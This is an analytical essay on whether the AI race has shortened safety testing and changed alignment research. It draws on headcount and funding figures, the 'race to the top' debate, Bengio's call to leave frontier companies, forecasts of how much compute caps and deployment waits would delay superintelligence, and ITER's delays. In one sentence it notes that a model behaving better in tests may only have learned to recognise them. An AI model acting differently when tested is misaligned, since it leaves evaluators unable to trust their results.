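AI companies would probably have some of these problems even without rivals. Most are young and have grown fast, so their procedures lag behind their size. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that information on safety procedures was so restricted within the company that it was impossible to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. Better management could have solved that without delaying any launches. Alignment is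 also a hard scientific problem, and some safety work is thin because nobody knows what better work would look like.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the success of ChatGPT drew its rivals into an open race, and gave testers six months. By 2025 it had several strong competitors and gave testers days. The timing is consistent with competition shortening the tests, but comparing one company before and after competition intensified is too crude to isolate that effect. Over the same period, OpenAI also grew, automated more of its testing, released more models and came to depend more on revenue, and each of these changes could have shortened the tests.

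A better study would compare launches within one company over a short period. Rivals mostly choose their launch dates without knowing how far the company's testing has progressed, so the timing of a surprise launch is close to random relative to that testing. If testing regularly became shorter after such launches, rivalry would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need a comparison group, such as specialised models with no direct competitor, to account for other changes during the same period.

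Suppose, with invented figures, that a company usually tests its main models for 30 days but for only 18 when a rival has just launched. Over the same periods, testing of its specialised models falls from 20 days to 17. The main models lost twelve days and the specialised ones three. Those three days might reflect an overworked testing team or a new automated tool, which would affect both groups. Subtracting them leaves nine days that the company probably cut because of the rival:

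(30 − 18) − (20 − 17) = 9 days

This method also has weaknesses. Companies often guess when a rival is about to launch and hurry in advance, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The number of days spent on testing is also a poor measure of how much testing was done, since a large team with good tools can do more in one week than a small one in three. The study would need to record how many staff worked on the tests, which tests they dropped and what faults turned up after release. Companies rarely publish these details, but outside evaluators could collect them if they worked inside the companies with access like an employee's, as Amodei wants.

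Other industries are a rougher comparison. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants. According to 华尔街见闻, he also cites aviation and thinks the push for safety has to come from outside the companies. Airlines compete fiercely on price, yet flying is very safe, largely because regulators hold all airlines to the same standards and none can gain by skipping an inspection. If AI is similar, rules that bind every company could restore much of the safety work that competition has cut, without requiring a monopoly. But aviation's rules are based on long experience of why aircraft crash, and AI regulators would have to write theirs with much less evidence.

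The amount of safety work that competition has cut may differ from the amount that would return if the race ended, because habits formed under pressure can outlast it. An international project would probably hire many of its managers and engineers from today's companies, and some of them would have spent their whole careers releasing systems first and fixing them later. If Robinson is right about the culture, the project would have to change it before the extra time did much good.

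## Whether competition has increased or reduced alignment research

People who argue about whether the AI race has helped alignment research often have different quantities in mind. Some mean the total amount of alignment research done each year, and others mean its share of all AI research. Still others mean relative progress, which is how fast researchers solve alignment problems compared with how fast AI becomes capable enough to make those problems dangerous. If 300 of 10,000 AI researchers work on alignment and a few years later 600 of 30,000 do, the total has doubled and the share has fallen from 3 percent to 2 percent, but neither figure measures relative progress.

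Relative progress matters most for deciding whether to end the race, because researchers have to finish the work before dangerous systems arrive. Roughly,

work done in time = yearly effort × years available

A race could double the number of alignment researchers and still reduce the total work done if it shortens the time they have. For example, 300 researchers working for 20 years contribute 6,000 researcher-years, while 600 working for eight years contribute 4,800. Even this comparison generously assumes that extra people can make up for lost years.

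### Researchers and money

The total amount of alignment research has clearly grown. A rough public count in September 2025 found about 620 people working full-time on technical AI safety and about 490 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical AI safety is a wider category than alignment, since it includes security and protection against misuse. But the count covers only organisations known for safety work and leaves out many academics and Chinese groups.

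It probably misses even more people inside the companies. It counts 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Olson (2026), in the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, about 200 of them at OpenAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total from 620 to about 910. Mentat objects that the column never defines safety work, so some of the 373 may work on stopping customers from misusing products.

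Funding has grown faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a grant-making platform, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what it expected them to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
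| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The sums overstate funding for alignment research. Some gifts are counted twice because one funder passes money to another, and Coefficient's billion dollars is for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. But correcting the sums would erase the threefold rise only if the overcount were proportionally much larger in the later year.

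Programmes for alignment alone are much smaller. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a fund called the Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants when its total funding reached £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The share of AI research

Olson's 373 people were about 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 staff at the four companies. That total includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the share of research staff who work on safety must be higher.

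Computing power gives a better idea of how a company divides its research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, while research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent. The estimate covers one week at one company, and it may understate the safety effort because some alignment research relies more on thought than on computing power.

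A small share of a company's budget can still be a lot of money. If Anthropic spent a hypothetical $20 billion a year on computing power for research, 6 percent would be $1.2 billion, about two-thirds of the 2026 total in the table. Any count that leaves out the companies' own spending could therefore miss a large part of the field.

Published research is a weaker guide. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic may be mostly an artefact, because Finke did not include the separate alignment blog where the company puts many of its safety posts. A commenter raised a more serious problem: frontier companies publish very little of the work that makes their best models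 more capable. Safety's share of publications will therefore tend to overstate its share of research, and it can rise simply because a company has become more secretive about capabilities.

### Progress relative to capabilities

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives a rough measure of the pace of capabilities development. It reports that an independent monitoring group found in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

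Alignment has no comparable measure. Researchers can score a model's ability to write software, but they can't easily score how close the field is to making a superintelligence trustworthy, and a model that behaves better in tests may only have become better at recognising them. The best available substitute is to measure inputs. Expected funding more than tripled in a year, while technical staff roughly doubled in three years, or about 27 percent a year. Alignment may be outpacing capabilities if its progress follows money, but it is probably falling behind if its progress follows experienced people. The second seems more likely in the short run, since new grants are only useful if there are people able to use them. AI assistants complicate this because they can also do some alignment research and aren't included in headcounts.

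Competition increases the total alignment work finished before dangerous systems arrive only if it raises yearly alignment effort by a larger factor than it speeds up capabilities. If it doubles both, researchers have half as many years and finish the same amount of work.

### The "race to the top"

Competition has helped alignment research in some ways. It led investors and customers to pay for strong models, which researchers can now study directly instead of guessing what such systems will be like. It also attracted ambitious people to AI, and some of them went into safety.

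The race has also created large fortunes, some of which may pay for safety work. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth each year would yield $37 billion for all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of where this money might go, estimates that $6.84 billion a year would go to safety in the strict sense, several times the total in Manifund's table. But in its base case, both main sources of money become much easier to spend only in 2028, which may be late for researchers who need years to turn money into results. Most of the earlier funding also didn't come from the race. Coefficient, by far the largest funder in 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune came from Facebook.

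Amodei makes a stronger claim, that competition can push companies to be safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that behaves responsibly is supposed to influence its rivals by publishing safety techniques they can copy, attracting talented people they also want, and sharing analyses of risk that help the public judge the whole industry. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

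Amodei's main example is hiring. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many chose it because of a responsible practice he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X after hearing this from a few candidates. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

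Some outside evidence supports the first half of this mechanism, that safety attracts staff. Jan Leike, a well-known alignment researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Fortune (2025) wrote that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have drawn some top engineers, though it also mentioned flexible working and the popularity of Anthropic's models with developers. Lazzaro (2024) thought that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping rivals to recruit. These are journalists' impressions of a few prominent people and don't show how much safety mattered to the typical candidate.

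The second half, that rivals then change what they do, rests mainly on Amodei's word. He was well placed to see it but has an obvious interest in believing it. There are signs that companies copy each other. Finke mentions critics who call some of OpenAI's alignment work derivative of Anthropic's, and gives the two companies' safety policies as an example. A race to the top should produce this kind of imitation, though the critics mean it as a fault. Amodei also points out that Anthropic committed alone to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that the White House accord then recommended similar steps for the industry. There is no evidence in either case that job candidates caused the change.

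Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but sees a flaw. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may praise X because they think they should, which could mislead a rival about what recruits want. The mechanism also works best for practices that candidates can see. Someone choosing between two offers can read each company's safety policy but can't easily tell which company investigates strange test results more thoroughly. The mechanism also depends on companies being desperate for people, so each recruit's opinion will matter less as AI systems take over more of the research.

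### What the race to the top costs

Amodei's strategy works best for the leading company, but he concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes, more harshly, that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it pulls its rivals into both races. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether Anthropic's safety practices would be enough to control superintelligence. If they would, getting every company to copy them might justify some acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, the world reaches the danger sooner with precautions that won't work. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the argument for going as fast as possible.

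Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company won't slow down unilaterally. According to the summary in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic treats pacing as something the industry must do together, makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

Anthropic's history is evidence that safety-minded people can intensify a race. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes how seven people left OpenAI in 2021, mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and hired most of their early staff from the AI safety community. The company they founded grew to more than 5,000 employees and a market value of over a trillion dollars, adding another strong competitor to the race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows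 now think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had set out to show that a careful company could succeed commercially and to make companies compete on safety. Anthropic may have made its rivals more careful and also made them hurry.

Alignment research can speed up a company's capabilities work even when the researchers don't intend it. Better-behaved models sell better, and a monitoring tool that catches bad behaviour lets a company give its agents longer tasks. The revenue then pays for more capabilities research. The alignment work still has value, but adding an alignment researcher to a company advances capabilities somewhat as well as alignment.

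Competition probably also wastes some of the work. Companies that don't trust each other build similar tools separately, and some keep useful results to themselves. Finke reports hearing from safety researchers at DeepMind that resources and permission to publish had become harder to get. It is hard to say how much is lost. The commenter who described how little capabilities work companies publish thought many were still good about releasing safety work, and two teams that study the same problem separately can catch each other's mistakes. A single project would remove the commercial reason for secrecy but might replace it with a military one.

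### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to quit the frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, he wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company or country must reach self-improving AI first because the others can't be trusted with it. In his view, none of them is ready to build it safely.

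Bengio admitted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. People who leave could join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio therefore has an interest in recruiting people who leave, but LawZero also answers the objection that they would have nowhere to continue their research.

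The formula for work done in time helps show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose, with invented figures, that company safety teams produce 40 percent of all alignment progress and that their work speeds up capabilities by 5 percent. If they all left and became half as productive, total alignment progress would fall by 20 percent, while the years available would rise by about 5 percent. The field would finish about 16 percent less work in time. If they kept 90 percent of their productivity, progress would fall by only 4 percent and the field would roughly break even. On these figures, leaving makes sense only if people can do nearly as much outside, or if their presence speeds up the companies by much more than 5 percent.

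The calculation leaves out politics. Coxon's departure helped draw attention to the race, and a wave of resignations might persuade governments to act, which could matter more than the lost research. But the people who stayed would be those least worried about the risks, and they would run the companies' remaining safety teams.

Some people have left frontier companies to work on safety elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition for making every frontier company underinvest in safety. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems. If companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes, the main advantage of staying would shrink, and Bengio's advice would set back alignment research much less.

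### What would have existed without the race

Whether competition has increased or reduced alignment research depends on what would have happened without it. If a single company had built equally strong models just as fast, most of today's alignment researchers would probably still have entered the field, because the models would have been just as interesting and worrying. The field began to grow quickly around 2020, two years before ChatGPT started the open race, which suggests that AI progress attracted people even when competition was milder. Compared with this single-company scenario, competition accounts for little of the total alignment research.

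Without competition, though, AI would probably have developed more slowly. Fewer people would then have been working on alignment by 2026, and with weaker models, but they would have had more years left to do their work. Whether they would have been better off depends on how much anyone could have learned from those weaker models.

Other fields show that safety work can come before commercial competition. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. One is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In the 1970s, researchers organised a moratorium on some experiments and then agreed guidelines that prohibited some kinds of work. They were mostly university scientists, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. They still competed for discoveries and prestige, but no company's survival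 depended on continuing the experiments.

The early history of penicillin suggests, by contrast, that valuable work can go undone for years when nobody is racing to do it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. According to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. An AI monopoly could neglect alignment in the same way, particularly if its models seemed to behave well enough.

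Drug companies, like airlines, put a lot of work into safety because regulators require it. Grace notes that Covid vaccines went through proper trials even while people were dying of the disease. The share of work that goes to safety may therefore depend more on regulation than on the number of companies.

The past benefits of competition are a weak argument against an international project, because the project would inherit the strong models and trained researchers that already exist. The case for keeping competition depends on whether it would do more good than harm from now on. An international monopoly would face little pressure from hiring to improve safety, since candidates who disliked its safety record could not take a job at a rival. Member governments and outside evaluators would have to apply that pressure instead.

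A monopoly could raise alignment's share of research without falling behind a rival. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates how a company under a speed limit might divide its computing power. In the example, capabilities research falls from 64 percent of the company's computing power to 19 percent, and other research, including safety, rises from 4 percent to 11 percent. That would raise the non-capabilities share of research from about 6 percent to 37 percent, though most of the freed computing power would go to customers. The figures describe competing companies that all accept the limit, not a sole developer. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if the industry coordinates on pacing, but doesn't say by how much.

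The greatest risk is that safety research would lose funding. TNW points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. If an international project took over frontier development, shares in the companies it excluded would probably fall, and shareholders who had planned to fund safety research would have less to give. Governments that wanted the research to continue would need to fund it directly, preferably through a body outside the project, since researchers who depend on a monopoly for both money and models would struggle to criticise it.

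## How much delay different limits would produce

How much time a limit on AI development would give alignment researchers depends partly on how fast AI would have advanced without it. Forecasters estimate the delay with takeoff models, which simulate AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. They run the model with and without the limit and compare when AI reaches a given level of capability. Nearly all the published estimates concern rules for competing companies, not an international project.

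### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

The best public evidence on pace comes from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR considered its overall figure of two uncertain and said that 1.3 or three would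 not surprise it.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. But many forecasters had expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

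Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. In October 2026 it reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

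OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed about 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. These figures don't show how much faster OpenAI's models were improving, because agents could finish half of all research tasks and barely speed up progress if the other half still had to wait for a person.

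Which limits would work depends partly on whether Anthropic's figures or Google's are more accurate. If new models greatly speed up research, making researchers wait before using them would delay it a lot. If Google's October report describes the industry better, the same wait would cause very little delay, but a cut in computing power would still slow research.

### How a limit becomes a delay

Companies improve their models by using more computing power for training and by developing more efficient algorithms. Developing those algorithms requires labour, from people and AI systems, and chips to test ideas. Better models then supply more labour, which helps improve the next models.

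Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the speed-up in AI progress to estimate how much AI must already be helping researchers. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, efficiency must be growing three times as fast as before. If efficiency had been contributing twice as much as compute, it would need to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

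The increase in labour must be larger still, because researchers also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same number of chips, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI is now multiplying labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR put little weight on them because people had answered without much thought.

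This formula implies, roughly, that removing nine-tenths of the labour would cut the rate of discovery to about a third, while removing three-quarters of the chips used for experiments would halve it. A limit on chips could slow discovery further, because it could also reduce the labour done by AI systems, which run on chips too.

Some forecasters do not model AI labour speeding up AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by how long the tasks AI can complete would take a person. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, and finds that halving the growth of computing power would also halve the growth of task length. On that assumption, a government could set the pace of AI progress by controlling the supply of chips. But the assumption also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone,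 which is the case that worries Cotra and Amodei most.

### Caps on computing power

Of these company rules, a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research has the longest estimated delay. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, the share is 64 percent without a cap, so capabilities researchers would lose about three-quarters of their computing power.

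A back-of-envelope calculation gives a similar figure. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down, roughly 12 months after the cap would begin. If research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, the cap would divide research speed by √(64/15), or about 2.1. Twelve months of work would then take almost 25 months, a delay of about 13 months.

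That result depends heavily on the assumption that research speed scales with the square root of computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses a similar relation, in which a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast. But if AI systems did most of the research and speed fell in proportion to chips, the same 12 months of work would take 51 months, a delay of more than three years. If speed scaled with only the 0.3 power of computing power, the delay would be about seven months.

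A cap on the share also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's stock tripled every year, 15 percent of it would equal 64 percent of the original stock after about 16 months. Its researchers would then have as many chips as before the cap, though the company would still be behind where it would have been without one. To hold the pace down, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage.

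The AI Futures Project has suggested much stricter limits. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give the example of requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research with published code and results, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. For a temporary pause, they would require companies to use all of their computing power to serve customers.

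Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing power between capabilities, safety and customers. In this model, giving safety researchers more compute delays dangerous capabilities only if the compute comes from capabilities research. If it comes from customers, dangerous capabilities arrive on the same dates as before.

Gan's results also suggest that the delay might add little. In one version of the model, early safety work paid for by customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. However, the regulator in the model has to meet a deadline for every capability level and can reduce services to customers only by a limited amount. These limits rule out a delay of many years, so the result is weak evidence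 about a long halt or Plan A.

Enforcing a cap also requires measuring computing power accurately. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable toward the cap, even if it also makes them safer, and admit there are many edge cases. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to around 6 percent. If that means six points of a company's total, a company capped at 15 percent might be using 21 percent, which under the square-root rule would make its research about 18 percent faster. Auditors would also need the company's cooperation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway.

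### Waiting periods

Amodei has proposed keeping the newest model out of research for 60 to 90 days, which would limit labour rather than chips. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version as an experiment.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how this could work in practice. A company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of a model. For a fixed number of days afterwards it could use that version only for safety testing. It could keep training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. To stop companies from avoiding the wait by taking small steps, annawang would compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

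Research continues during a wait, but with an older and less useful assistant, so each wait initially sets research back by less than its full length. These delays add up, because a late model also delays every model after it.

Suppose each new model takes six months of work at today's speed, and each model doubles the speed of research. The table gives the month in which a company finishes each model, with no wait and with a two-month wait.

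| Model | No wait | Two-month wait | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 15.0 | 3.4 |

After finishing the first model in month 6, the company works at the old speed for two more months and completes two of the six months of work on the second model. It does the remaining four at double speed, which takes two months, and finishes in month 10 instead of month 9. The fifth model is 3.4 months late, which is longer than the two-month wait. If new models did not speed up research, each would take six months with or without the wait, so the wait would not delay them.

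The AI Futures Project's estimates follow the same pattern. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports median delays for two milestones. The earlier one is an AI as good as the best human researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The later one, which Lifland calls "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

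| Limit on competing companies | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI that dominates top experts | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
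| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that dominates top experts | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The two sets of estimates for waiting periods agree well, but they come from the same takeoff model, so an error in the model would affect both. In both sets, longer waits produce less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, the first 14 days of waiting produce 37 days of delay. The next 46 add 89 more, which is still nearly two days of delay for each day of waiting, so a longer wait would help. Lifland recommends a longer wait, and the August proposal suggested a nine-month lag.

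A real 60- to 90-day rule might achieve less than the table suggests. Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he called a generous assumption. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he has said could greatly reduce the risk.

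The model estimates only a tiny delay from postponing one pretraining run by six weeks. Researchers can use that time for experiments and then start the run with better methods, which recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

A cap takes chips away on its first day, while a wait has its main effect later, once each new model speeds up research a lot. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think the two are similarly good, with caps perhaps slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The combined delay would probably not equal the sum of the two, because new models would arrive less often under a cap, so there would be fewer waits.

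### What the estimates depend on

The date when superintelligence would arrive without any limit is very uncertain. In Bodkin's takeoff model, changing the assumption about research judgment, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, moves that date by well over a year, which is longer than the estimated delay from any limit in the table.

The delay may be less uncertain than the date, because forecasters use the same assumptions with and without the limit, so some of the errors cancel. Errors about how well AI systems will choose experiments don't cancel. If the systems remain poor at this, human judgment will hold research back, and taking away the newest model will slow it less. If their judgment improves quickly, each new model will speed up research more, and the same wait will produce a longer delay.

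The sooner superintelligence would arrive without a cap, the less delay a cap generally adds. A rule that halves research speed adds one year if superintelligence is one year away and three years if it is three years away. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's range for the acceleration is wide, from 1.3 to three times the old pace, so the delay estimates could change a lot. A cap that began in mid-2027 instead of January would have less remaining time to extend and might miss part of the intelligence explosion.

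*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing very early and resuming before the critical period may add no time to that period, or even shorten it. For example, chips and new methods could pile up during the pause and make development faster afterwards. The essay argues instead for limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

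A slower pace may also prevent some accidental delays. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If better safety work had prevented a three-month setback, a rule that slowed progress by five months would have caused a net delay of only two. Alignment researchers might still be better off, because they could plan around a steady limit more easily than a sudden crisis.

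### A project that sets its own pace

An international project would not need to commit to a fixed percentage or number of days. Competing companies have reason to go as fast as a rule allows, so the rule largely determines the delay. A single developer could slow down further whenever its tests found something it did not understand, and stay slow until it understood the result. If a dangerous level of capability were six months away at full speed, a project working at a quarter of that speed would take 24 months to reach it, which is a delay of 18 months. A ten-year delay like Plan A's would require this kind of restraint for far longer than any of the estimates for companies assume.

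By the same arithmetic, a weak limit would slow a merged project less than it would slow separate companies, because the project pools their computing power. If three equal companies each had 100 units of computing power and used 64 for capabilities research, a 15 percent cap would leave each with 15 units for that research. A project that merged all three under the same cap would have 45. On the square-root rule, it would do capabilities research at about 84 percent of one uncapped company's speed, compared with 48 percent for each capped company. The project would need a 5 percent cap to get back down to 15 units.

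It would also have to slow the search for better methods. If Lifland's estimate is about right, a project that paused its large training runs for six weeks while its researchers kept looking for better methods could gain only a few days.

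## Delays in large international science projects

An international project might be slow even if it tried to go fast, because many governments would have to agree on its budget, its managers and the location of its data centres. Science projects run by several states have often finished years late, but so have national ones, so only part of the delay comes from sharing control. The rest comes from building something difficult for the first time.

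### ITER's schedule

The best-known case is ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can work as an energy source. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it together. For years its main target was "first plasma", the moment when the machine first holds the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place.

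In 2008 the US Department of Energy expected the ITER fusion reactor to produce its first plasma in 2016, according to a 2014 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. By early 2014 ITER's official date was 2020, but American officials called that unrealistic and planned for 2023. ITER's *First plasma* (2016) announced a new date of December 2025. ITER (2024) then replaced that target with a "start of research operations" in 2034.

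The 18 years between the 2016 and 2034 targets overstate the delay, because the targets are for different milestones. The plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test of a machine that still lacked key parts, whereas the machine that starts up in 2034 should be nearly complete. Milestones that appear in both the 2016 and 2024 schedules slipped less. Full magnetic energy moved from 2033 to 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for high fusion power, moved from 2035 to 2039. Slipping four years over eight years of work is still a large delay.

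ITER has recently done better. In July 2026 it installed the sixth of the nine modules that form the reactor's core almost six months early, and ITER (2026) moved the expected date for the last one from December 2027 to mid-2027. Workers lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Luo (2026) reports in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* that all the large components of the core have now reached the site. This is a modest achievement, since the schedule was rewritten two years ago. But ITER says its teams have learned from each module how to install the next one faster, which suggests that inexperience caused some of the earlier delay.

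### What sharing control cost ITER

ITER's clearest delay from international politics came before construction began. Europe, China and Russia wanted to build the reactor at Cadarache in France, while Japan, South Korea and the United States wanted Rokkasho in Japan. ITER's site evaluators had approved both places, according to Physics Today's *ITER Impasse Illustrates Challenge of Site Selection* (2004). The members could have decided by a four-to-two vote if one country had switched sides, but they wanted unanimity. The talks lasted 18 months, from just before Christmas 2003 to 28 June 2005, according to ITER's own history.

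The compromise affected how ITER was run. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that Japan got to name the first director general as consolation for losing the site, and that the members later let it name the second, Osamu Motojima, as well. Motojima said that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the most qualified people regardless of nationality. The chairman of ITER's council said that Motojima had the power to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

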